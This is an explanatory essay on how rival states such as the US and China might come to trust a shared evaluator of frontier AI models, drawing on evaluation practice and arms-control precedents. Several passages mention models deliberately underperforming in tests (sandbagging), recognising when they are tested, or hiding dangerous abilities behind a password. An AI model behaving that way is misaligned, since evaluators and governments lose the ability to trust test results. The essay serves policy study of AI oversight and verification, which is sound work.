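# What would make geopolitical rivals trust the same evaluator of frontier AI models

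## What would it mean for two rivals to trust the same evaluator?

Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) test what AI models can do, especially whether they can do anything dangerous. Some allied governments already cooperate on this work, and the British and American testing institutes have examined models together. Such cooperation is much harder between the United States and China, where most of the leading models come from, because each government has reasons to doubt the other's results. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a new dialogue between the two countries is to share testing methods and set up an alert channel for serious AI incidents. Accepting the same body's findings about each other's models would go further than sharing methods. What would have to be true of that body, and of its tests, before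 both governments would act on what it found?

### Frontier models and how evaluators test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same general-purpose model can write a letter, correct a computer program and answer questions about virology. Its weights are a very large set of numbers that fix how strongly its many small processing units act on one another. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers, using enormous amounts of data, until the model's outputs are good. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with government-nominated advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, including China. The resulting weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies them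 has the model and can train away its developer's safeguards.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), describes the work fairly fully. The institute's staff start with a path to harm, such as an inexperienced person trying to make a pathogen, and write tasks that correspond to steps on that path. Some tasks are sets of questions, and others are long assignments that the model carries out as an agent using software tools. Experts may also spend days probing the model by hand. The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have, say, only an internet connection. Nobody can responsibly (or in many cases legally) run the real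 task for biological weapons, so researchers substitute harmless procedures that require similar skills, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

A model's first answers usually understate its ability, so testers try to draw out the rest, which is called elicitation. They reword the prompts, add tools, train the model further on similar problems, and switch off or break the safeguards that make it refuse. To do this, the institute's staff want a version of the model without refusals, permission to train it further, and regular conversations with the developer's engineers. Even with all that, they wrote that they had a long way to go before they could claim to have found the most that a well-motivated user could get out of a model. Testers can also overstate a model's ability if they tune their methods on the same tasks that they later score, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

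Human experts then grade the answers, or a second AI model does so from a marking scheme after the testers have checked its grades against those of experts. A raw score means little without a baseline, such as the performance of specialists, novices, or earlier models. The last step is to compare the result with a capability threshold, an agreed level of a dangerous ability at which some rule begins to apply. The institute says it aims to define in advance which results would count as above the threshold, so that nobody can change the criteria after seeing the score.

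Developers do much of this testing themselves. They know the model best and have unlimited access to it, but they also have a commercial interest in releasing it. Government testers can bring in classified knowledge about weapons and the people who might seek them. A third-party evaluator tests a model without being its developer or user. A government institute fits that description well enough at home, but a rival government may not see it as a third party, because it belongs to the other side.

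None of these testers can yet certify that a model is safe. The AI Security Institute's staff thought the science was too young for that, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues still describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use. They add that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested.

### Two states and one limit

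Suppose, as a running example, that two rival states, A and B, each have companies that build frontier models. The states agree that any model able to help with biological weapons beyond a set level must have safeguards before it is released. Each state has a new model nearly ready, and each must satisfy itself that the other's model complies with the agreement.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a rule requires developers to test frontier models for how much they widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment.

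Such a rule leaves a lot of room for argument, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the agreement puts a model over the limit if an uplift study finds that it raises the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in procedure by 15 percentage points or more. Of 50 people who use A's model, 40 per cent succeed, compared with 20 per cent of another 50 who use only the internet. The measured gain is 20 points, but with groups this small the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 17.5 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 to 37.5 points. B's officials will see a breach, and A's will reply, correctly, that the study has not established one. Even with 500 people in each group, the margin would be about 5.5 points, and the range would still extend slightly below the limit, to about 14.5 points.

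Real studies have run into the same problem. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier uplift studies of biological risk found little or no effect, mostly with small samples and no statistical significance, while a more recent one found substantial help on stand-in tasks. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards. A company can settle its own doubts by choosing caution and accepting the burden. Doubts between rivals are harder to settle, because one state asks for caution and the other has to bear the burden.

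### What an evaluation can and cannot verify

Evaluating a model is different from verifying an agreement, which means checking whether a state or company keeps a commitment. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that an evaluation uncovers something about a system, whereas verification mostly confirms or refutes a claim that somebody has already made. In the running case, A has declared that its model is below the limit, and the evaluation helps verify the agreement by supplying evidence about that claim.

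It cannot supply everything. Baker and colleagues point out that one could own a perfect set of tests and still be unable to run it confidentially, or be unaware of hidden models that ought to go through it. They split the verification of rules on large-scale AI into four tasks:

- confirming that the declared models and their outputs came about as the developer claims;
- confirming that those models have the required properties, which is where evaluation results belong;
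- accounting for all the computing done in known data centres;
- making sure that no hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, are at work.

Evaluation thus bears mainly on one of the four tasks. Even after a sound test of A's model, B would not know whether A released the model that the evaluator saw, whether the promised safeguards run on the released version, or whether A has released an undeclared model under another name. An evaluator can help with the first two questions if the agreement gives it the necessary access. The third calls for other means, such as chip monitoring, whistleblowers or intelligence work. Baker and colleagues set aside the question of whether the limit was sensible in the first place as a separate, unsolved problem.

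### Opposite fears

When the evaluator examines A's model, B relies on the verdict and fears that the evaluator will pass a dangerous model. If A's model is over the limit and A releases it without safeguards, terrorists anywhere may get help from it, and B's population is as exposed as A's. B will also have held back its own companies for nothing. Baker and colleagues describe this as the problem with one-sided restraint, because the careful state weakens its own industry and still faces the hazard from its rival's systems.

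An evaluation can wrongly clear a model without any dishonesty, if the testers fail to draw out what the model can do. The developer may also deliberately hold the model back during the test, or the model itself may deliberately perform below its ability, a behaviour called sandbagging that researchers have observed in experiments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) observes that external evaluations today rest almost entirely on trust that developers are not acting as adversaries, so they offer little protection against a determined developer. That trust is reasonable when a company has invited its own government's testers in, but not when a state expects to gain from cheating.

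A has other worries. The most obvious is theft, since the evaluator needs to run the model, and someone who can run a model from its weights may be able to copy them. The testers could also learn things that help B. Good elicitation means finding prompts that defeat the safeguards and extra training that brings out more ability. B could use the prompts to attack A's systems and the training methods to improve its own. Bucknall and colleagues list both the leak of sensitive information and the sharing of elicitation techniques among the risks of joint evaluation, and add that a partner with privileged access could compromise the model or the test equipment.

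A also fears a false accusation. A mistaken finding that its model is over the limit would delay a release, perhaps by months in a race where months matter, and would give B a grievance to use elsewhere. As the invented study above shows, this could easily happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The evaluator can't solve the problem by reading doubtful results more strictly or more leniently. Failing every model whose true gain might exceed 15 points would mean accusing some harmless ones, while failing only those whose gain certainly exceeds 15 points would mean clearing some dangerous ones. Better tests reduce both errors, but for any given quality of test, a rule that gives B more protection also exposes A to more false accusations.

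The positions reverse when the evaluator tests B's model. Each government therefore has both sets of fears at once, one about its own model and the other about its rival's.

### Four conditions for a shared evaluator

These fears lead to four conditions. The fear that an evaluator will wrongly clear a dangerous model calls for *competence*, meaning that the tests must find the abilities the model has. Testers fall short of this when they lack the skill, time or access to bring out an ability that later users will find.

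The same fear is a reason to require *authenticity*, which means that the tested model is the real one. Authenticity fails when A submits a weaker copy for testing and releases the stronger original.

The fear of theft and exposure creates a need for *secrecy*, which means that nothing beyond the agreed result may leak. Secrecy fails when an inspector or a tampered test machine leaks the weights or a list of the model's weak points. The evaluator also has secrets to protect. Questions about biological weapons can reveal what their writers know, and a developer who records the questions can train the next model to handle them. The AI Security Institute's staff ask for guarantees against such recording.

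*Impartiality*, meaning that no side steers the verdict, addresses both B's fear of a false clearance and A's fear of a false accusation. It fails when an evaluator that depends on one state for money, staff or access judges borderline cases in that state's favour.

Scher and Thiergart list much the same criteria for states that want to evaluate each other's models: the evaluation must test the right model, protect both parties' sensitive information, and measure what it should. They don't list impartiality as a separate criterion. When A and B test each other directly, each knows whose side the tester is on and can discount the findings accordingly. Impartiality becomes a separate condition when a third body gives the verdict and both states are supposed to believe it.

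### Why one side's trust is easier to win

For the purposes of an agreement, a state trusts an evaluator if it will act on a verdict it dislikes. Such trust need not involve any goodwill. Depending on the verdict, B lets A's release go ahead without protest, or A holds back its own release.

It is easy to design an evaluator that one rival would trust, but the measures that win its trust can lose the other's. If A's own institute tested A's model on A's premises, with staff A had vetted, A would not need to worry much about secrecy, but B would have no particular reason to believe the result. If B's scientists tested the model instead, with access to the weights and as much time as they liked, B could be fairly sure of competence and authenticity, but A would have handed its most valuable technology to its rival.

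A neutral body does not remove the difficulty, because the conditions conflict no matter who does the testing. Deeper access makes the tests more competent but also makes a leak more likely. Secret questions keep developers from coaching the model, but they also prevent A from checking that the questions are fair. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes a similar "transparency-security tradeoff", in which even basic facts such as a data centre's location may give away something of strategic value. The brief also notes how hard it is to identify a third party that all sides trust as an auditor. No current evaluator has that standing in both Washington and Beijing.

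Bucknall and colleagues rank evaluation among the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on, harder than research into verification methods or drafting common protocols, but they do not advise against trying. By their reasoning, the risk depends heavily on what is tested and how, so some joint evaluations may still be feasible. Joint work on whether models give false or biased answers exposes few state secrets. Testing whether a model stays within a limit on help with biological weapons is much riskier, because the questions are sensitive, the model must run without its safeguards, and a wrong verdict in either direction could do serious harm.

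## Why would a suspicious state accept an outsider's verdict at all?

A state can find out about a rival's weapons by spying or by sending its own inspectors. Spies often learn too little, and the rival may refuse to admit inspectors who work for its adversary. An outsider's verdict is then worth considering, even for a government that would rather trust nobody. Political scientists have studied both how much a state can safely reveal and whose word its rival will believe.

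### How much a state can afford to show

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, when an agreement could usually produce the same balance of power more cheaply than an arms race. Fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state that wanted its rival's confidence could in principle open every base and factory to inspection. Coe and Vaynman argue that such openness is itself dangerous, because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race. They call this the transparency–security trade-off, the term that the UN board's scientists later used for AI.

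They set it out in a game between a host, which may secretly arm, and an inspecting state, which watches for it. In each round the inspecting state either offers a division of whatever the two states dispute or takes a costly step such as counter-arming or war. The host decides whether to admit monitoring and whether to pay for a secret attempt at new arms. Under an arms control deal, the host gets a better offer for not arming and loses it if the inspecting state finds out. The host has no reason to cheat secretly as long as

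δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

In this formula, λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given round, τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k is what the attempt costs. G is how much more the host gets from having the new arms than it would get after the deal collapsed. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict, and so the most the inspecting state could offer as a reward. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts payoffs that come a round later. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

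Monitoring must catch a larger share of attempts when a state can reach a decisive weapon faster. With invented values of S = 2, G = 9, k = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, it must catch at least 33 per cent of attempts if the chance of success per round is 10 per cent, and at least 81 per cent if that chance is 20 per cent.

The host state will also refuse a deal if monitoring would reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or out-arm it than to keep the deal. A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the host. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions, even though both states would gain from an agreement. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, some level of monitoring short of perfect would always be enough, however tempting the cheating. They show in an online appendix that their main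 results still hold when both sides can arm.

The evidence comes from three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States could not follow Iraq's weapons programmes from outside, and it learned of important parts of them only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Thorough inspection would have had to cover Saddam's palaces and the office that both hid the programmes and ran his personal security, at a time when the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits, almost always to sites of this kind, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

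Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow a battleship through years of construction. They never agreed on limits for armies or aircraft, which would have required inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could count for itself, often by satellite. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did include inspections, but only after negotiators had narrowed them.

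Coe and Vaynman draw on what officials wrote and said at the time, so they make a good case that the trade-off mattered in these negotiations. It is less clear how often the trade-off decides the outcome elsewhere. They calculate that the three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure reflects the size of only three cases. Domestic upheavals, such as a change of leader, can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

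For frontier AI, the trade-off looks severe. General-purpose models have both civilian and military uses, and a secret advance could quickly bring an advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement to pause frontier development and finds that it becomes harder to sustain over time. As computing power grows during the pause, a party that cheats needs less time to reach the level where development stopped, and the other side has less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation lasts just under 19 months.

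Openness also brings the risk of theft, and even the questions in a test can be a form of spying. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the example of a tester who discovers a military weakness by checking whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The paper adds that a check would avoid the trade-off between openness and security if it proved compliance and revealed nothing else.

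Coe and Vaynman see a third party as one way to come closer to showing a rival that the host is complying without revealing anything else. The host could show an outsider everything, and the outsider would tell the rival only whether the host was complying. But both states would have to believe that the outsider was able and willing to do its job. The rival might fear that the outsider would conceal evidence of cheating, and the host might fear that the rival's spies would infiltrate the outsider, as American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq.

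### Whose word a suspicious state believes

Some theory suggests that a suspicious state may have reason to believe a source with a known bias over a neutral one. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), Calvert modelled a decision maker who must rely on imperfect advice, and found that preferring an adviser with a known bias can be rational. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. If an adviser who nearly always favours military action recommends against it, the leader learns something that a neutral adviser's doubts would not have revealed.

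Calvert's advisers are biased, but they do not choose whether to lie. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) examines when a mediator who could lie would tell the truth. Suppose a mediator warns one side that its opponent will fight unless it gets a concession. A mediator who only wants to prevent war has a reason to give this warning even when it is false, because a worried side offers more and a better offer makes war less likely. The side being warned knows this and ignores the warning. It will believe a mediator who shares some of its interests, because that mediator would have said so if it could safely concede less.

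Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain, and Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 Russia, which Serbia regarded as friendly, warned the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

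The cases fit the theory but don't test its most surprising part, because neither messenger was neutral. Kydd also notes that one scholar doubts that the threat of invasion moved Milošević. *Biased Mediation*, which later modeled how disputants choose a mediator, finds that biased and neutral mediators are equally effective once both parties have accepted them.

For a neutral evaluator, Kydd's argument mainly implies that favouring neither A nor B isn't enough to be credible, because the evaluator may still care a great deal about the consequences of its verdict. If the agreement pays the evaluator's staff and could collapse when a model fails, the staff have a reason to pass doubtful models, and B will discount their passes. Kydd remarks that a stranger who tells someone the time has no reason to lie, because the stranger has no stake in the answer. An evaluator should be as close to that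 position as possible, with a budget and future that don't depend on its findings.

Other people can also check an evaluator's test records or repeat its experiments, which is impossible with a mediator's private judgement of an enemy's resolve. But the more of this evidence the evaluator has to keep secret, the more a state has to rely on the evaluator's word.

Suppose A's and B's institutes both test A's model. If A's institute fails the model, B can believe the result, because that institute had a strong incentive to pass it. If B's institute passes the model, even a government that distrusts B can believe the result. Each institute is most credible when it gives the verdict its own side least wants to hear. A single body cannot be biased in both directions on the same question, so two partisan institutes have an advantage over it.

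The advantage is limited because a partisan institute that expects many rounds of testing could give honest but inconvenient verdicts on unimportant models and save its one false verdict for a model that matters. Kydd also notes that knowledge and bias tend to come together. Haig's long association with British officials let him judge British intentions well, but it also made him useless to Argentina. Similarly, many people who understand A's models best will have worked for A's companies.

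### What suspicion does to a verdict

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much suspicion can weaken a verdict. In this example, which uses invented figures, there is a 30 per cent chance before any test that A's model is over the agreed limit. An honest evaluator fails 90 per cent of models over the limit and mistakenly fails 5 per cent of those within it. B suspects that A may secretly control the evaluator, perhaps through its funding or staff, and that a controlled evaluator would pass every model.

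If 3,000 of 10,000 such models are over the limit and 7,000 are within it, an honest evaluator wrongly passes 300 of the first group (10 per cent) and rightly passes 6,650 of the second (95 per cent). Of the 6,950 models that pass, 300, or 4.3 per cent, are over the limit.

If B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A controls the evaluator, B should expect 2,000 of the 10,000 models to pass automatically, including 600 over the limit and 1,400 within it. An honest evaluator tests the other 8,000 and passes 240 of the 2,400 over the limit and 5,320 of the 5,600 within it. In total, 7,560 models pass and 840 of them are over the limit, so the chance of a violation after a pass is 11.1 per cent.

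A suspects the opposite, that B controls the evaluator and that it fails everything. The table uses the same method for each case. In each sum, the first number comes from controlled evaluators and the second from honest ones.

| Verdict | Suspected control | Models over the limit | Models within the limit | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | None | 300 | 6,650 | 300 ÷ 6,950 = 4.3% |
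| Pass | 20% chance, by A | 600 + 240 = 840 | 1,400 + 5,320 = 6,720 | 840 ÷ 7,560 = 11.1% |
| Pass | 50% chance, by A | 1,500 + 150 = 1,650 | 3,500 + 3,325 = 6,825 | 1,650 ÷ 8,475 = 19.5% |
| Fail | None | 2,700 | 350 | 2,700 ÷ 3,050 = 89% |
| Fail | 20% chance, by B | 600 + 2,160 = 2,760 | 1,400 + 280 = 1,680 | 2,760 ÷ 4,440 = 62% |

If B suspects that A controls the evaluator, B has less reason to trust a pass for A's model. But an evaluator under A's control would never fail that model, so B can infer from a fail that the evaluator is honest and still put the chance of a violation at 89 per cent. Likewise, if A suspects that B controls the evaluator, A has less reason to trust a fail but can trust a pass as much as before. When each state suspects the other, the one that dislikes the verdict always has a reason to reject it.

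A may know more about its own model than these figures assume. The 62 per cent figure better fits a third country that shares A's suspicion and must decide whether to support B's complaint. For such a country, the suspicion has the same effect as a higher rate of false alarms, because it would expect a harmless model to fail 24 per cent of the time instead of 5. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model, but note that a high rate makes a deal harder to sustain, because a state that has kept its word may still face punishment.

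Better tests can offset little of this suspicion. If B's suspicion stays at 20 per cent, a controlled evaluator would still pass the 600 violating models even if the test never missed a violation, and the chance of a violation after a pass would be 8.2 per cent. With the original test, halving the suspicion to 10 per cent would reduce that chance to 7.9 per cent. How much risk to accept is a political choice. Harack and colleagues observe that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. If B could accept a 10 per cent risk, then under the original test it would accept a pass from an evaluator it knew to be honest, but not from one it thought A had a 20 per cent chance of controlling.

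### When both sides repeat the test

Suppose teams from A and B test the model separately, and an onlooker thinks each team has only a 50% chance of being honest. A dishonest team from A passes everything, and a dishonest team from B fails everything. Honest teams are as accurate as before, and their mistakes are independent.

Agreement between two teams that nobody fully trusts can be very good evidence. B's team now passes only 5 per cent of models over the limit and 47.5 per cent of those within it, because it fails every model when it is dishonest. A's team passes 55 per cent and 97.5 per cent. Multiplying these rates shows that both teams pass about 83 of the 3,000 models over the limit and about 3,242 of the 7,000 within it. After two passes, the chance of a violation is 2.5 per cent, which is lower than after a pass from a single evaluator that everyone knows to be honest. After two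 fails, it is 93 per cent.

When the two teams disagree, the states learn almost nothing. If A's team passes the model and B's team fails it, the chance of a violation is 30.4 per cent, almost what it was before the tests. With these figures, the teams would split about half the time. The states would need to decide beforehand what to do about a split, or they would be left with their original dispute. Harack and colleagues suggest that several parties could build their own evaluation tools, compare the results, and examine the tools more closely wherever the results differ.

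Repeating the test also helps little if both teams make the same mistake. Harack and colleagues give the example of two checks that a cheat could evade 20 per cent and 5 per cent of the time. If the checks are independent, the cheat would evade both only 1 per cent of the time. But two honest teams that used the same questions and methods could easily miss the same violation. Both would certainly be wrong if A gave them a weaker substitute model, and probably also if it gave them one that hid its dangerous abilities until somebody entered a password. A different kind of evidence, such as a whistleblower's account, would then help more than repeating the tests. Baker and colleagues therefore want several largely independent layers of verification.

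A second team may even make the first less honest. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a friendly adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. Sometimes the leader is better off without the friendly adviser, because the better-informed one will then tell the truth. Similarly, A's team, which knows the model best, might start to play down its findings if it expected B's team to exaggerate.

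A would take the greatest risk, because it would have to give B's scientists the same access that made inspection dangerous. An information barrier, a device that shows inspectors only an agreed result, could reduce that risk, but B's team would then have to trust the device.

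## Whom have rivals let inspect them under arms control?

When two rivals have agreed on inspections in the past, they have nearly always sent their own people to inspect each other rather than bring in a third party. Letting B's scientists examine A's model would follow that precedent, though it may sound like more than any government would accept.

### Who inspects whom

The most systematic evidence comes from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden, which keeps a database of arms control agreements since 1817. According to the Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, its researchers classify the content of each agreement in detail. One dataset lists "verified compliance mechanisms", provisions that let someone other than the inspected state check whether it is keeping the agreement. A single treaty can contain several. The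 dataset records who inspects, what the inspection is for and how much access the inspectors get.

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) sorts 99 of these mechanisms, dating from 1959 to 2015, by type of inspector. Of the 61 in bilateral agreements, 58 (95 per cent) provide for party-on-party inspection, in which the states bound by an agreement inspect each other. In agreements among more than two states, the parties inspect each other under 53 per cent of the mechanisms, a body created by the treaty inspects them under 26 per cent, and an existing outside body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), does so under 21 per cent.

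International bodies run only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms, but they are responsible for 9 of the 13 provisions for challenge inspections, which follow up one state's suspicion of another. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters most when relations are hostile.

These are quick results from a two-day online research sprint in April 2026. More than 20 teams took part, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* page. Chennery's team found the 99 mechanisms in 31 agreements, while Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, reported the same 99 in 33 agreements. The two teams' percentages still agree.

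A bigger limitation is that the data cover what treaties allow, not how often inspectors went or what they found. Several of the 61 bilateral mechanisms may also come from one negotiation, so they can't be counted as 61 separate decisions. The correlation between the number of parties and the type of inspector has an explanation that has little to do with trust. A treaty with 100 members has 4,950 pairs of states, far too many for each pair to arrange its own inspections, so a large treaty needs an institution even if its members get on well. The database also leaves out every agreement that failed because the rivals could not settle on an inspector.

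*Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that treaties with more verification mechanisms had slightly fewer states that signed without ratifying, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant. Even a strong correlation would not show that good checks reassure governments, because governments may negotiate good checks only when they already mean to keep the deal.

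In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) scored agreements from 0 to 100 on how demanding their verification was, using weights they chose themselves. The top three were all between Washington and Moscow: the START I and New START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons (58.7 and 56.8) and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (53.7). The team credits symmetry, since each side had as much reason and ability as the other to insist on thorough checks. That is plausible, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came fourth (48.8), even though international inspectors checked only Iran.

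In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found no oversight in nearly 40 per cent of the 128 agreements in the database. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

### At the factory gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A factory in the closed Soviet city of Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. The Americans worried that the Soviets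 might ship an SS-20 inside an SS-25 canister.

The negotiators agreed to have inspectors watch the factory's gates. From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived at Votkinsk, patrolled the perimeter and checked outgoing traffic day and night, but they had no right to enter the factory. When a railcar big enough to hold a banned missile came out, they measured it, and from 1990 they also pulled it through an X-ray system called CargoScan. The scan gave the length and diameter of the missile's second stage, which was 2.87 metres long in an SS-20 and 3.07 metres in an SS-25. That 20-centimetre difference let the inspectors tell the missiles apart without learning how an SS-25 worked. Eight times a year, they could also pick a missile at random and have its canister opened. After each inspection, both sides kept an original of the report, as FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes.

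The United States had no factory comparable to Votkinsk, because it assembled no missile that resembled a banned one. The treaty still let Soviet inspectors watch the gate of a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. The reason was reciprocity, according to FAS's history, which also reports that Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how the Americans were treating the Soviet team in Utah.

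The arrangement came close to breaking down in March 1990. Soviet officials objected to CargoScan's X-ray safety procedures and the storage of its magnetic tapes, among other things, and did not accept that it was ready for use. On 1 March a railcar came out carrying a missile that the Americans wanted to scan. The two sides agreed to keep it in a building in the American compound, under constant American watch, while their governments discussed the matter. On 9 March the Soviets took it away unscanned, though they opened the canister when the Americans asked. Two more railcars left the same day after only a manual inspection.

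The US Secretary of State then protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and a small delegation from each country spent five days at the plant. FAS records that they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let the system work. By the end of March the Americans were scanning railcars.

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union met in a Special Verification Commission to resolve questions between themselves, with no outsider to decide who was right (Reagan Library, 1987). This worked while both wanted the treaty to last. The right to inspect expired in 2001, after 13 years. The United States raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, and withdrew in 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces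 (INF) Treaty* identifies the disputed weapon as a cruise missile. Even a permanent team at Votkinsk might have missed it, because the treaty provided for gate monitoring only at plants linked to ballistic missiles.

Gate monitoring would be much less useful for A and B, because a copy of a model's weights can leave through a network cable, whereas missiles are large and leave a factory by rail. Nobody knows of an outward measurement, like the length of a missile stage, that separates a model over the limit from one below it.

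### Measuring each other's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is closer to the running case, because it set a numerical limit and the two sides disagreed about how to measure compliance. It capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Neither superpower had ratified it by the late 1980s, largely because of this disagreement over verification.

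Seismic waves recorded far away can be used to estimate the size of a nuclear explosion, but the local rock affects their strength. The United States preferred an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into the ground near the bomb, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface measure how fast it shortens. A larger explosion crushes it faster. Using this method requires a country to let its rival's technicians install equipment near a nuclear weapon shortly before it explodes.

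At their Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to try out the methods together in what became the Joint Verification Experiment, and their foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow the following May. The Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* reported that 34 American technicians were at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk during the preparations, while Soviet scientists worked in Nevada. The Americans set off a nuclear device in Nevada on 17 August 1988, the Soviets set off one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, and teams from both countries measured both explosions on site.

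On the day of the second test, the White House said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). This left little time for a serious comparison of measurements, and the White House was promoting the method. Better evidence came in June 1990, when the two presidents signed new verification protocols that provided for both seismic and on-site measurement. The treaty was ratified that December.

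The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the ratification to the experiment's success. The experiment certainly helped, but relations had been improving since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and it would hardly have taken place without that improvement. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, also find that the wider negotiations changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists.

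In 1988, the superpowers tested their measuring methods on two agreed nuclear explosions before relying on those methods to judge compliance. A and B could likewise have both teams evaluate two older models, one from each country, to find out how far their results differ before a new release depends on them. Agreement would be harder to reach than it was in 1988, though, because the ability that testers find in a model depends partly on how well they draw it out, whereas an explosion's yield is the same whoever measures it.

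### A joint agency with crossed inspectors

Brazil and Argentina, once competitors in nuclear technology, came to inspect each other through a shared institution. Their presidents began opening the two nuclear programmes to each other in the mid-1980s. In 1990 officials met five or six times to write one set of rules for nuclear material in both countries. According to a participant's account in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Designing and Implementing Bilateral Inspections in Argentina and Brazil*, they first planned for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other country, without creating a new organisation.

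A treaty of July 1991 instead created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. As in the original idea, Brazilian inspectors examine Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors examine Brazilian ones, but they now do so on the agency's behalf.

An inspection begins at ABACC, where the inspectors learn about the facility and collect their equipment and metal seals. The operator accompanies the inspectors throughout the visit as they verify the stock and flow of nuclear material and check the operator's accounts and measuring systems. Afterwards they write a report, return the equipment and enter their data in the agency's database. According to Dias (2024), the inspectors make the first assessment of the results themselves, and the frequency of visits depends on factors such as the type and quantity of material on site. In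 2009, according to the news agency IPS, Brazilians made 58 visits to Argentine facilities and Argentines made 60 to Brazilian ones.

ABACC says it sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentina and Argentine inspectors to Brazil to keep the results impartial. A Brazilian has no patriotic reason to overlook missing nuclear material in Argentina. But the two countries could still agree to go easy on each other, and outsiders would have no way to tell. In December 1991, Brazil, Argentina and ABACC gave the rest of the world some assurance against this by signing a further agreement with the IAEA, which brought international safeguards to both countries as well.

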